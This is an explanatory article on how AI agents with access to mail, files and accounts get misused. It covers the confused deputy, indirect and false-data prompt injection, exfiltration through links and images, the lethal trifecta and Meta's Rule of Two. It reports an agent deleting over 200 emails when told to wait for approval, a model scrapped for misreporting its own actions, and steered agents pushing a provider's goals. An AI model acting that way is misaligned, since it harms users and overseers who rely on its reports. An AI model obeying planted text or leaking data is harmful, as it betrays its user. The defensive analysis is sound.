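# Security risks of AI agents that can use email, code and accounts, and the older advice to keep AI off the internet

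## How an AI agent comes to act with its user's permissions

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools in a loop, with little or no supervision of each step. Such agents reached millions of ordinary users during 2026. They read their owners' mail, edit code, book travel and buy goods through the owners' own accounts. An agent with permission to read a mailbox and send messages from it can therefore do harm with both permissions, and a stranger who manages to steer the agent can use them without learning a password. Older advice, found in fiction and in AI research, held that an AI system should have no connection to outside networks at all. Both the present threat and the older advice concern what such a system can reach, and on whose authority.

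Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, used email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can help word a message, while an agent can in theory receive a message from a colleague, work out how the user would want to reply, and send the reply on its own.

### The model, the context window and the loop

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or delete a file itself. Before each step, it reads a single stream of text called the context window, which contains standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model then writes either an ordinary answer, which the surrounding software displays, or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as send an email or run a command.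 The software carries out the request using whatever permissions it holds and adds the result to the context window. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox. The assistant has one tool for reading mail, another for searching the user's files and a third for sending mail. The model first outputs a tool call that requests the unread messages. The software fetches forty of them from the mail provider and pastes their text into the context window. One message mentions a contract, so the model calls the file search to find its expiry date. Then it writes the summary. The model never uses the tool for sending mail, but that tool is available at every step, and nothing in the loop restricts its use to what the summary requires.

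The forty messages came from forty senders, some of them strangers, and the model receives their text in the same input as the user's request. The messages are untrusted content, meaning any text the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. Such text can make a model depart from what its user wants, which security researchers call prompt injection.

The context window also has a limited size. When a long session fills it, some agents compress the earlier text and continue, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* calls context compaction. The compressed text may omit an instruction from the start of the session.

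### Where the authority comes from

The model only writes text, so the permissions belong to the software around it. That software can get them in several ways, which come with very different limits.

The most orderly way to give an agent these permissions is an access token, a digital credential that lets software use an account without the password, within stated limits. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user signs in to the account, reviews the services and permissions that the app requests, and completes the provider's authorisation. The provider then issues a token, which the agent's software sends with every later request. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* states that ChatGPT uses OAuth, the usual standard for such grants, to access companies' files, emails and documents. A token's limits are called scopes. A scope might allow software to read mail but not send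 it, and the mail provider enforces this on its own servers, whatever the model writes.

The narrower a scope is, the more it protects the user. In February 2026, Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* examined 1,937 add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Of these, 336 requested access to Google Workspace and 170 to Microsoft 365. The requested scopes included changing mail, writing to calendars and using all of a user's online file storage. Once the user had agreed, the agent reused the tokens without asking for approval of each action. Cyera sells data security and its tone is alarmed, but the add-ons were in a public marketplace where anyone could check what they requested. Other products add controls within the scope. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT checks an action against the provider's permissions, the employer's policies and its own safety protections, and may refuse it outright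 instead of asking the user for approval.

A logged-in browser session has no scope to limit an agent, so the agent can do whatever the account holder can do on that site. When a person signs in, the site gives the browser a small piece of data that marks later requests as coming from that person. An agent operating the browser inherits that mark, and the site will usually treat its clicks as the owner's. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can now sign in to websites with the help of a password manager. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has gone further and can now operate the other applications on a user's computer, VentureBeat reported in 2026, when Codex had 3 million weekly developers.

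An agent can also get its user's permissions through the command line, the text interface for giving a computer direct orders. A program that a user starts there normally runs under that user's identity, so it can read, alter or delete any file that the user can. According to OpenClaw's own documentation, *Security* (2026), an agent with this access can run arbitrary commands, read and write files, use network services and send messages.

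An agent with command-line access can also reach the keys stored on the machine. Programs often keep passwords and access tokens in ordinary files, and an agent running as the user can open those files, including ones for services the user never meant to connect. The agent may also keep its own store of keys. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* explains that OpenClaw's configuration file contains the keys and tokens for every service it uses. The security firm Hudson Rock has documented a case where data-stealing malware took the entire file from an infected computer. Anyone who has that file can run a working agent in the owner's name. Some add-ons ask for private keys or passwords instead of using tokens. Cyera counted more than 127 of these, and in some cases they requested the master password to a password manager.

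Developers can restrain part of this with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks software can reach. Meta runs its agent Muse on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds the agent and the user's data. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement. An agent confined to such a machine cannot reach the files on the user's laptop. The inbox assistant could usually still send mail from there, because the mailbox is on the mail provider's servers and the token also opens it from inside the sandbox.

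All of these routes give the agent privileged access, meaning permission to read private data or take consequential actions in someone's name. The user granted this access for their own purposes. The mail provider's server checks the token and its scope but cannot check whose purpose a request serves.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew about this weakness long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, is the standard account. It describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, lost its billing records about eleven years earlier. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

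Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Later the staff altered the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and record them in a file that was also in SYSX. Customers had no right to write in that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a special licence to write files there.

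The billing file was also in SYSX. One customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had broken in, and every component had worked as designed. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write customers' output into SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the staff added the licence in a different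 part of the system.

Hardy explained that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from both the customer who started it and its licence, and could not state which it was using for a particular file. In the now-standard sense, a confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and is tricked into using it for another.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object named on it. Under this design, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name. A customer who has no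 ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to it, and the compiler uses its own ticket only for the statistics file.

The inbox assistant is the same kind of deputy, but the people involved have different roles. At Tymshare, the person who started the program misused authority that belonged to the company, whereas the person who starts an agent is usually the victim, and the misuse comes from a third party whose text the agent reads. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to send out a private file, the mail provider allows the message because the token is valid, much as the operating system accepted the program's valid licence.

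The older remedy does not carry over directly to agents. The only kind of outside input that mattered to Tymshare's compiler was a file name, and its programmers knew exactly which line of code handled it, so they could attach the customer's ticket to that line. An agent takes in whole documents, and the model uses everything in the context window together to produce its next action, so no line of code separates the user's wishes from the stranger's.

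### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the usual source for the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Tymshare's compiler violated this principle because it needed to write only one statistics file but had permission to write to a whole directory. If its permission had covered only that file, it could not have overwritten the billing records.

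The compiler could still have been confused. Hardy notes that the statistics file also needed protection, because a customer could have named that file and spoiled it. Least privilege limits the damage a deceived program can do, but it does not prevent the deception. That limit is a considerable benefit for a system that is hard to protect from deception. An inbox assistant that can only read mail might be misled into writing a false summary, which could still cause trouble, but it could not send the user's tax records to anyone.

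It is hard to decide which permissions an agent needs for its present task. A compiler has a fixed job, but a personal agent is attractive because its job is open-ended, and its user typically grants permissions once, at set-up, for everything it might later do. For example, an agent needs to read email to summarise an inbox, and to send email to answer an invitation. Unless someone withdraws the permission to send between tasks, the agent also holds it while summarising the inbox.

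Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines "confinement" as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. An agent that reads private mail poses the same problem, but many users want it to send information out as part of its work.

### OpenClaw and its exposed control interfaces

OpenClaw is the best-documented example of an agent with very broad access. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and finally OpenClaw. It spread quickly in late January 2026, and by early February more than 150,000 people had starred it on the code-hosting site GitHub.

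Users install the software on their own computer or a rented server, where it runs continuously in the background. It connects to messaging services they already use, such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and passes each incoming message to the part of the program that calls the language model, according to freeCodeCamp's guide. The model generally runs elsewhere. OpenClaw forwards instructions to models such as Anthropic's Claude and can carry them out using files, commands and a browser, according to Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*. When email and calendar are also connected, a single program has access to tokens, browser sessions, the command line and stored keys. A timer also triggers it at intervals, so it can act without being asked.

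OpenClaw's January documentation stated that no "perfectly secure" set-up exists. Its current security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each installation and warns against sharing an agent among people who do not trust one another. That is a reasonable assumption about who gives the orders, but a trusted operator still receives mail from people who may not be trustworthy.

In some installations even the first assumption failed. In an investigation of OpenClaw published on 9 February, MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reported that a security researcher had found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet on 25 January. Owners use these pages to configure the agent and talk to it. Outsiders could read the configuration file, including the credentials for connected applications. They could also type requests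 into the chat and have the agent use its add-ons, which led to root access, meaning full administrative control, inside the container where the agent ran.

A container is a type of sandbox, so administrative control of it does not by itself give control of the whole computer. But the credentials inside this container gave access to accounts outside it. The finding came from a researcher, and MITRE's summary does not report that criminals had used the same interfaces. The agents followed instructions from anyone who used those interfaces, which their owners had left publicly accessible, so there was no need to trick the model.

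Other counts are far larger, but they include installations visible from the internet whether or not an outsider could have commanded them. TechRadar reports that Censys, an internet-scanning company, found more than 21,000 publicly exposed installations before a security update at the end of January. Cyera found 24,478 servers with a different scanning service, but added that most were not online.

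MITRE's criticism of OpenClaw's design matters more for agents in general than the number of careless owners. It found single agents that had full access to the file system, credentials and network communication, with no boundaries between these privileges and no approval step. The same agent took in outside text and carried out highly privileged actions. OpenClaw does have settings that require a person to approve certain kinds of action beforehand, and the project has since released several security improvements. TechRadar still judged the default settings insufficient and recommended using a dedicated machine or container with minimal permissions.

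### Personal agents at the end of 2026

OpenClaw users had to install and configure a server program. The large companies have removed that step. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. On 21 October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. About a quarter of them used it on any given day, or roughly 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data from a few weeks after the launch, which showed more than 3 million people giving the agent at least one instruction a week. Shopping was the most common use in October. Apart from shopping, the most common connections were for personal productivity and to services like email and calendar, so the inbox assistant is now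 an ordinary product.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to its $100-a-month plan. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, and they can connect to more than 4,000 applications. Ortiz reports that OpenAI also plans to give them their own email addresses so that users can forward messages to them. Strangers will also be able to send messages to those addresses unless OpenAI restricts who can.

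*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes the work that the journalist Casey Newton handed over to his Dot in an early trial. The agent declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped to complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. Much of this work involves reading what outsiders have sent and responding with private information. The agent is useful because it can do this, and an attacker would want it to do the same.

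### Error, independent aims and outside misuse

An agent with this much access can do damage without any attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. Instead, it deleted more than 200 messages from her main inbox (TechBriefly, 2026). Yue called this a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026): she had tried the agent on a small test inbox, and her main inbox was so large that context compaction probably removed her instruction.

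A model might also pursue its own aims against its user's wishes, with no outsider involved. On 28 September, the day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. Such false reports weaken one of the user's main safeguards, asking the agent what it did, though they do not prove that a model has hidden goals. Fear of a model with its own aims motivated much of the older advice on isolation, including AI boxing, which means keeping a system cut off from the world except for a narrow, watched channel.

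An outsider can misuse an agent even when its owner has made no mistake and the model isn't working against its user. The agent may be working properly by every ordinary test, using permissions its user granted deliberately and a token the provider rightly accepts. The attacker has to get text to the agent, and if the agent reads mail, anyone who knows the email address can do that.

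## How text that an agent reads becomes a command

An ordinary mail program only displays a stranger's email, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent has no separate step for that decision, because it processes the stranger's words and the user's request together.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes the context window, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model passes these numbers through many layers, and in each layer the numbers for one token change in response to the tokens before it. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a probability:

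p(next token | token 1, token 2, ..., token n)

Here the n tokens are everything in the context window. The software picks the next token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. It produces tool calls the same way.

Nothing in the formula separates a token the user typed from a token in a stranger's email, so developers add labels. OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models lists five roles for messages: system, developer, user, assistant, and one for text that a tool returns, such as a retrieved email. Companies also rank the sources. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority, and the model is supposed to follow the higher level when two instructions conflict.

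These labels are also just tokens in the sequence. The developer's software inserts them, but they affect the model's response only because training rewarded the model for using them. An operating system refuses a forbidden write because its code checks every request. By contrast, a model that has learned to treat text from tools as untrusted will usually do so, and developers can find out how often only by testing it.

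Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels affect a model's internal numbers. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from those numbers. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, which included passages where the model reasoned privately before answering. With the correct labels, those passages scored 85% as the model's own reasoning. They scored 83% with every label removed, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words. The labels made almost no difference because the model was identifying the speaker by style.

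Another of their tests, which used 200 real conversations and four models, is closer to the case of a hostile email. Text that sounded like a user but carried the label for tool output still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never above 20% as tool output. The scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attempts that scored lowest as user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those that scored highest succeeded 70%. The models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may be better at distinguishing user text from tool output.

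### The comparison with databases

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, modelling it on SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a text that contained an order to write something else. GPT-3 followed the order in the text, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain a trick. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that this was a security flaw, because companies were already building products by adding customers' input to the end of their own instructions.

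Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username. If the visitor types punctuation that ends the name, followed by a new command, the database runs the new command and may delete a table or reveal its contents. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database can use that text only as a value to fill the blank, whatever it contains.

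Willison hoped language models could have something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately, but attacks placed in the data still worked. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered separate inputs extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the way language models were then designed.

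In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals were drawing the wrong lesson from the comparison. He pointed out that a database treats commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Marking some of the text as data, or training the model to prefer the user's instructions, adds a distinction between commands and data to a technology that lacks one. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a version of Hardy's confused deputy that has no complete remedy.

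He also worries about a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. People first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of software, and if breaches follow, they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt.

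Other parts of computing also enforce the separation between instructions and data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, gives the example of the no-execute bit, which marks an area of memory whose contents the processor must never run. An agent's context window has no equivalent marker.

Researchers have tried to build a separation between instructions and data into the model itself. In an ordinary model, a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's document. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model design that rotates the embeddings of data, so that they differ from the embeddings of instructions from the first step. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training, but still fell well short of what a parameterised query guarantees. *On the Inseparability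 of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models that represent both in the same way and have no enforced separation cannot perfectly prevent data from acting as instructions.

### Direct and indirect injection

Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the person giving the model its input is the attacker. In September 2022, Twitter users did the same to a recruitment start-up's bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This embarrassed the company, but the bot had no access to private files or a mailbox that an attacker could misuse.

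In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, when chatbots were just beginning to search the web. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would be typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves documents, anyone who can write one of those documents can give the model instructions without having access to it. They compared processing such a document to running a program from an unknown source.

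They demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools, on test applications they had built, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser, and text on the page that was invisible to the user changed what the chatbot did. They wrote that an attacker can leave hostile text on a website or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, send it by email, or persuade people to paste it in themselves.

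Much of the paper was a forecast of personal assistants that would read instructions in an email, look up private data and send mail accordingly, and of hostile messages that would spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. It supported these predictions with worked demonstrations but did not measure how often the demonstrations succeeded. But the products it described now exist, including the inbox assistant.

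### The inbox example, from email to summary

The attack begins when a stranger emails the user. The email may look like a newsletter or an invoice, and some of its text may be invisible to a human reader. The stranger does not need to know what files the user keeps. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker may only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. A more capable assistant can therefore also be more useful to an attacker.

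Later, the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the agent retrieves the stranger's message along with the other thirty-nine. The stranger's message enters the context window labeled as a tool result, and everything up to this point has worked as intended.

The model then computes its next step from the whole sequence, which determines whether the attack succeeds. If it treats a passage in the stranger's message as a request from the user, the most probable next step may be one that serves the stranger. OpenAI traces several kinds of safety failure to this same root cause, that "the model may follow the wrong instruction". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and likewise traces every attack it covers on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", where a principal is the party for whom an agent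 acts. Chu classified the papers alone, but the agreement is to be expected, since the model has to attribute each request to someone and has no dependable way to do it.

Models often do not follow commands planted in the text they read. Ye and colleagues hid a simple false command in a web page and asked an agent with command-line access to summarise the page. In 100 attempts per model, most models sent out a private file 0% to 2% of the time, but one open model did so 26% of the time. This was a plain, familiar kind of attack, and the same models did much worse against a less familiar one.

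If the model mistakes text it has read for a command, it writes a tool call. Before that call, the error exists only inside the model and may still have no effect. In the inbox example, the model might request a search of the user's files, receive a document and then request that it be sent to an outside address. Both requests are correctly formed and the access token is valid, so the software and the mail provider accept them.

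Finally, the model summarizes the forty messages for the user, because the original request is still in its context window. The summary may be perfectly accurate. The session looks normal unless the product displays every tool call or the user happens to check the sent mail folder.

### False data that the agent takes as fact

Even if a developer could stop a model from ever obeying an instruction in an email, the agent would still have to believe some of what it read to do its job. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether that is true.

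Users also want agents to follow some outside instructions, such as those that come with an add-on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with web browsers, which constantly load code from other sites. A browser usually has a record of the address each piece of code came from and can restrict what the code does. An agent has no equally reliable record of where a sentence came from, and no reliable way to limit how that sentence affects its behavior.

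*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes a form of indirect injection that exploits this need to believe data. A mail tool returns each message as a record with separate fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. The agent treats the address as trustworthy and is supposed to be wary of the body, but the model receives both in the same stream of text. In the paper's example, the body of one email imitates the layout of a record, so the model reads the email as two, the second apparently from someone the user knows.

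Their notation makes the difference precise. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. When an attacker succeeds with a hidden instruction, the model behaves as if A had been part of I:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

When an attacker succeeds with false data, the model behaves as if A had been part of T:

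model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In the second case the agent keeps working on the user's task. The user might tell it to act only on messages from a particular colleague, and it might act on a message forged to look like one of theirs.

Models are also harder to protect than databases because they respond to rough imitations of punctuation. A database recognises only exact punctuation, so programmers can protect it by altering a few characters. When the researchers stripped out every character that might help to imitate a record, attacks on one common data format succeeded at most 3% of the time. But the models' accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths use the same characters.

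The researchers reproduced the attack in real products. A false entry in a product review caused web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, to press the wrong button, such as the one to buy. Three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a project's maintainer and ran the command it recommended. They also approved a harmful code change whose description made it appear that a review had already been done. Most of these products asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they showed was based on the same false data. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the button attack because it gave page elements random names that an outsider could not predict. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

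To measure the weakness in models alone, Choi and colleagues gave six models from late 2025 a set of 157 test cases, some with planted data and some without, and asked simple questions such as who wrote the first comment. The share of attacked cases in which the model returned the planted answer ranged from 31% to 43% for records in the common data format and from 33% to 100% for web pages.

They then tested a complete agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking and other services. Of 935 attacks that used hidden instructions, 0.2% succeeded. Of 108 attacks that used false data, 49.1% did. The researchers also tried several defences:

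| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

A filter trained to detect injections flagged 326 of the 935 hidden instructions and none of the 108 false-data attacks. Only strict tracking stopped every attack, but it also made the agent fail at most of its ordinary work.

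The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The hidden instructions came from an existing public collection, which developers have had time to train against. The researchers wrote the false-data attacks for this study and assumed that the attacker knew the format of the agent's data. Still, the results show that a model can become very good at ignoring familiar commands from strangers without becoming any more careful about the information they supply.

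### Content from a service that the agent consults unasked

Proactive personal agents watch for moments when they might help, look up options and propose one without being asked. OpenClaw's timer already lets it act without a request, and proactive agents extend this to advice. They read material from shops, travel companies and other providers that the user may never have heard of, and combine it with what they know about the user.

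*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines what a provider could gain from this position. In its scenario, the provider can write only the text that accompanies its own product. It cannot see the user's private information, change the published facts about any product or give the agent new permissions. The provider uses its text to give the agent three general directions: keep this product in view, connect it to what you know about the user, and offer help with the next step. The provider doesn't know why a particular user might want the product, but the agent can work that out from the user's notes and history.

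The researchers built 144 test situations by combining 24 kinds of task with two user profiles and three levels of product quality. In each, the agent could recommend one of three options, and a simulated user then made the final choice. GPT-5 played the agent, six models played the user, and the experiment ran in three published test environments. The researchers ran each situation once with neutral text from the provider and once with the steering text. They measured how often the user explicitly chose the provider's product.

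Steering raised that share in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The average rose by 77.4 percentage points in one environment, from 9.5% to 86.9%, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in the other two.

Much of the effect came from the use of private information. In the environment with the largest effect, with GPT-5 as both agent and user, 11.8% of users chose the product after neutral text and 43.8% after text that only kept the product in view. Adding directions to connect the product to the user's circumstances raised the share to 79.9%, and adding offers of help as well raised it to 88.2%. With offers of help but no personal connection, the share was 34.0%, lower than the 43.8% from only keeping the product in view.

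The researchers also looked at 25 tasks with longer conversations, of up to five exchanges each, in which the provider wanted the user to agree to something such as an unpaid responsibility or a recurring commitment. Full agreement rose from two tasks (8%) to six (24%), which is too few to say much about the size of the effect. The agent's own conduct changed more. It gave the provider's goal real support in 92% of conversations, up from 32%.

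All of these users were language models, which may be easier to persuade than people, and the study compared steering text with neutral text rather than with ordinary advertising. Every product met the user's basic requirements. Fewer users chose the weaker products, and in a separate test simulated users rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration for their needs. The experiment therefore tested choices among reasonable options, where the agent's advice is most likely to decide the outcome and a bad motive is hardest to spot.

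The provider in this study gains a sale without receiving any private data, and the agent stays within its permissions. The agent needs only to read the provider's text, know something about the user and have the user's trust. Removing its ability to send mail or spend money would not prevent this, because the user makes the purchase.

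## Which combinations of access make an attack harmful

A shop can profit from steering an agent's advice without learning anything about the user, but stealing the user's data requires moving it from the agent to somewhere the thief can read it. Security researchers call this exfiltration. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a simple test for whether an agent is vulnerable to exfiltration.

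### The lethal trifecta

An agent has the lethal trifecta when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out. Removing any one of these stops the data theft. Suppose a stranger's email tells the inbox assistant to find the user's tax records and forward them. The attack fails if the assistant cannot open the user's files, or if it reads only the user's own notes and so never receives the email. It also fails if the assistant cannot send anything out. The assistant might still copy the records into its summary, but only the user reads the summary.

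Willison prefers this protection to filters because it does not depend on the model detecting the attack. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

His post listed 17 cases in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025, where the EchoLeak attack arrived by email. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data had left. But such a fix protects only one product, and users now connect tools from many suppliers to the same agent. A mailbox can meet all three conditions by itself because it holds private messages, receives messages from strangers and can send new ones.

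*When Safe Skills Collide*, a 2026 study of add-ons for agents, looks for dangerous combinations of permissions that arise only when a user installs several add-ons together. It counts the trifecta as one of ten such combinations and defines it as access to credentials, permission to read files and outgoing network access. The definition leaves out untrusted content because that depends on what the agent reads while it works, so a list of permissions shows only part of the danger.

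### How data leaves without an obvious "send" action

An agent that can't send email may still be able to leak private data by requesting a web page. When software requests a page, the site receives the full address and usually records it. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), an attacker can trick a model into requesting an address containing private data, then read the data in the site's records. The request may happen in the background, when the software loads an image or previews a link, so the user sees nothing unusual.

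In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security used an image to extract data from Salesforce's agent, in an attack Willison describes called ForcedLeak. They submitted hostile text through a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, its answer included an image whose URL contained potential customers' email addresses. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired and the researchers had bought it.

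In May 2026, researchers found a similar leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Although only the user received these messages, opening one could load outside images, and the requests for those images could send an attacker the links for downloading the user's files.

Data can also leave through a service the agent is allowed to use. Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that hostile text could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Two months earlier, PromptArmor had found a related problem in Google's coding tool Antigravity, whose default list of permitted sites included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

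Even an agent's choice of which links to open can reveal private information. Claude's ordinary chat product could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a site where the sequence of links Claude followed gave away the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from opening links it finds on fetched pages.

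ChatGPT automatically loads only addresses that an independent index, with no access to users' conversations, has already found on the public web. For other addresses, it looks for another source or warns the user. OpenAI had decided that a list of trusted sites was too weak a protection, partly because a trusted site may forward visitors elsewhere. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* extends the same mechanism to searches made by OpenAI's research tool. Searches also need protection. In September 2025, hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent put a company's client data into a web search that an attacker could read.

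### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta describes theft, and an attacker may want to do something else, such as delete files or send insults in the user's name. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers more of these harms. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it states, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

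- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent "changes state" when it alters something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a message or paying a bill. A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context window. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

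Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam message with instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The developer could let the bot read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, or run it in a test environment with no real data. Alternatively, the developer could let the bot read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

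An agent's access may also change partway through a session. It could begin by browsing the internet with no private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. External communication must be cut off first and stay off, because the agent may already have read hostile text by the time it reaches the private data.

The table below applies both rules to five kinds of agent.

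| Agent | Reads untrusted content | Has private data or sensitive access | Can send data out | Can change things that matter | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail summariser, read-only | Yes | Yes | No | No | False or slanted summaries |
| Web researcher with no private data | Yes | No | Yes | No | False findings; leak of whatever the user typed in the request |
| Mail sorter that can delete but not send | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Lost or hidden messages |
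| Full inbox assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft, deletion, messages in the user's name |
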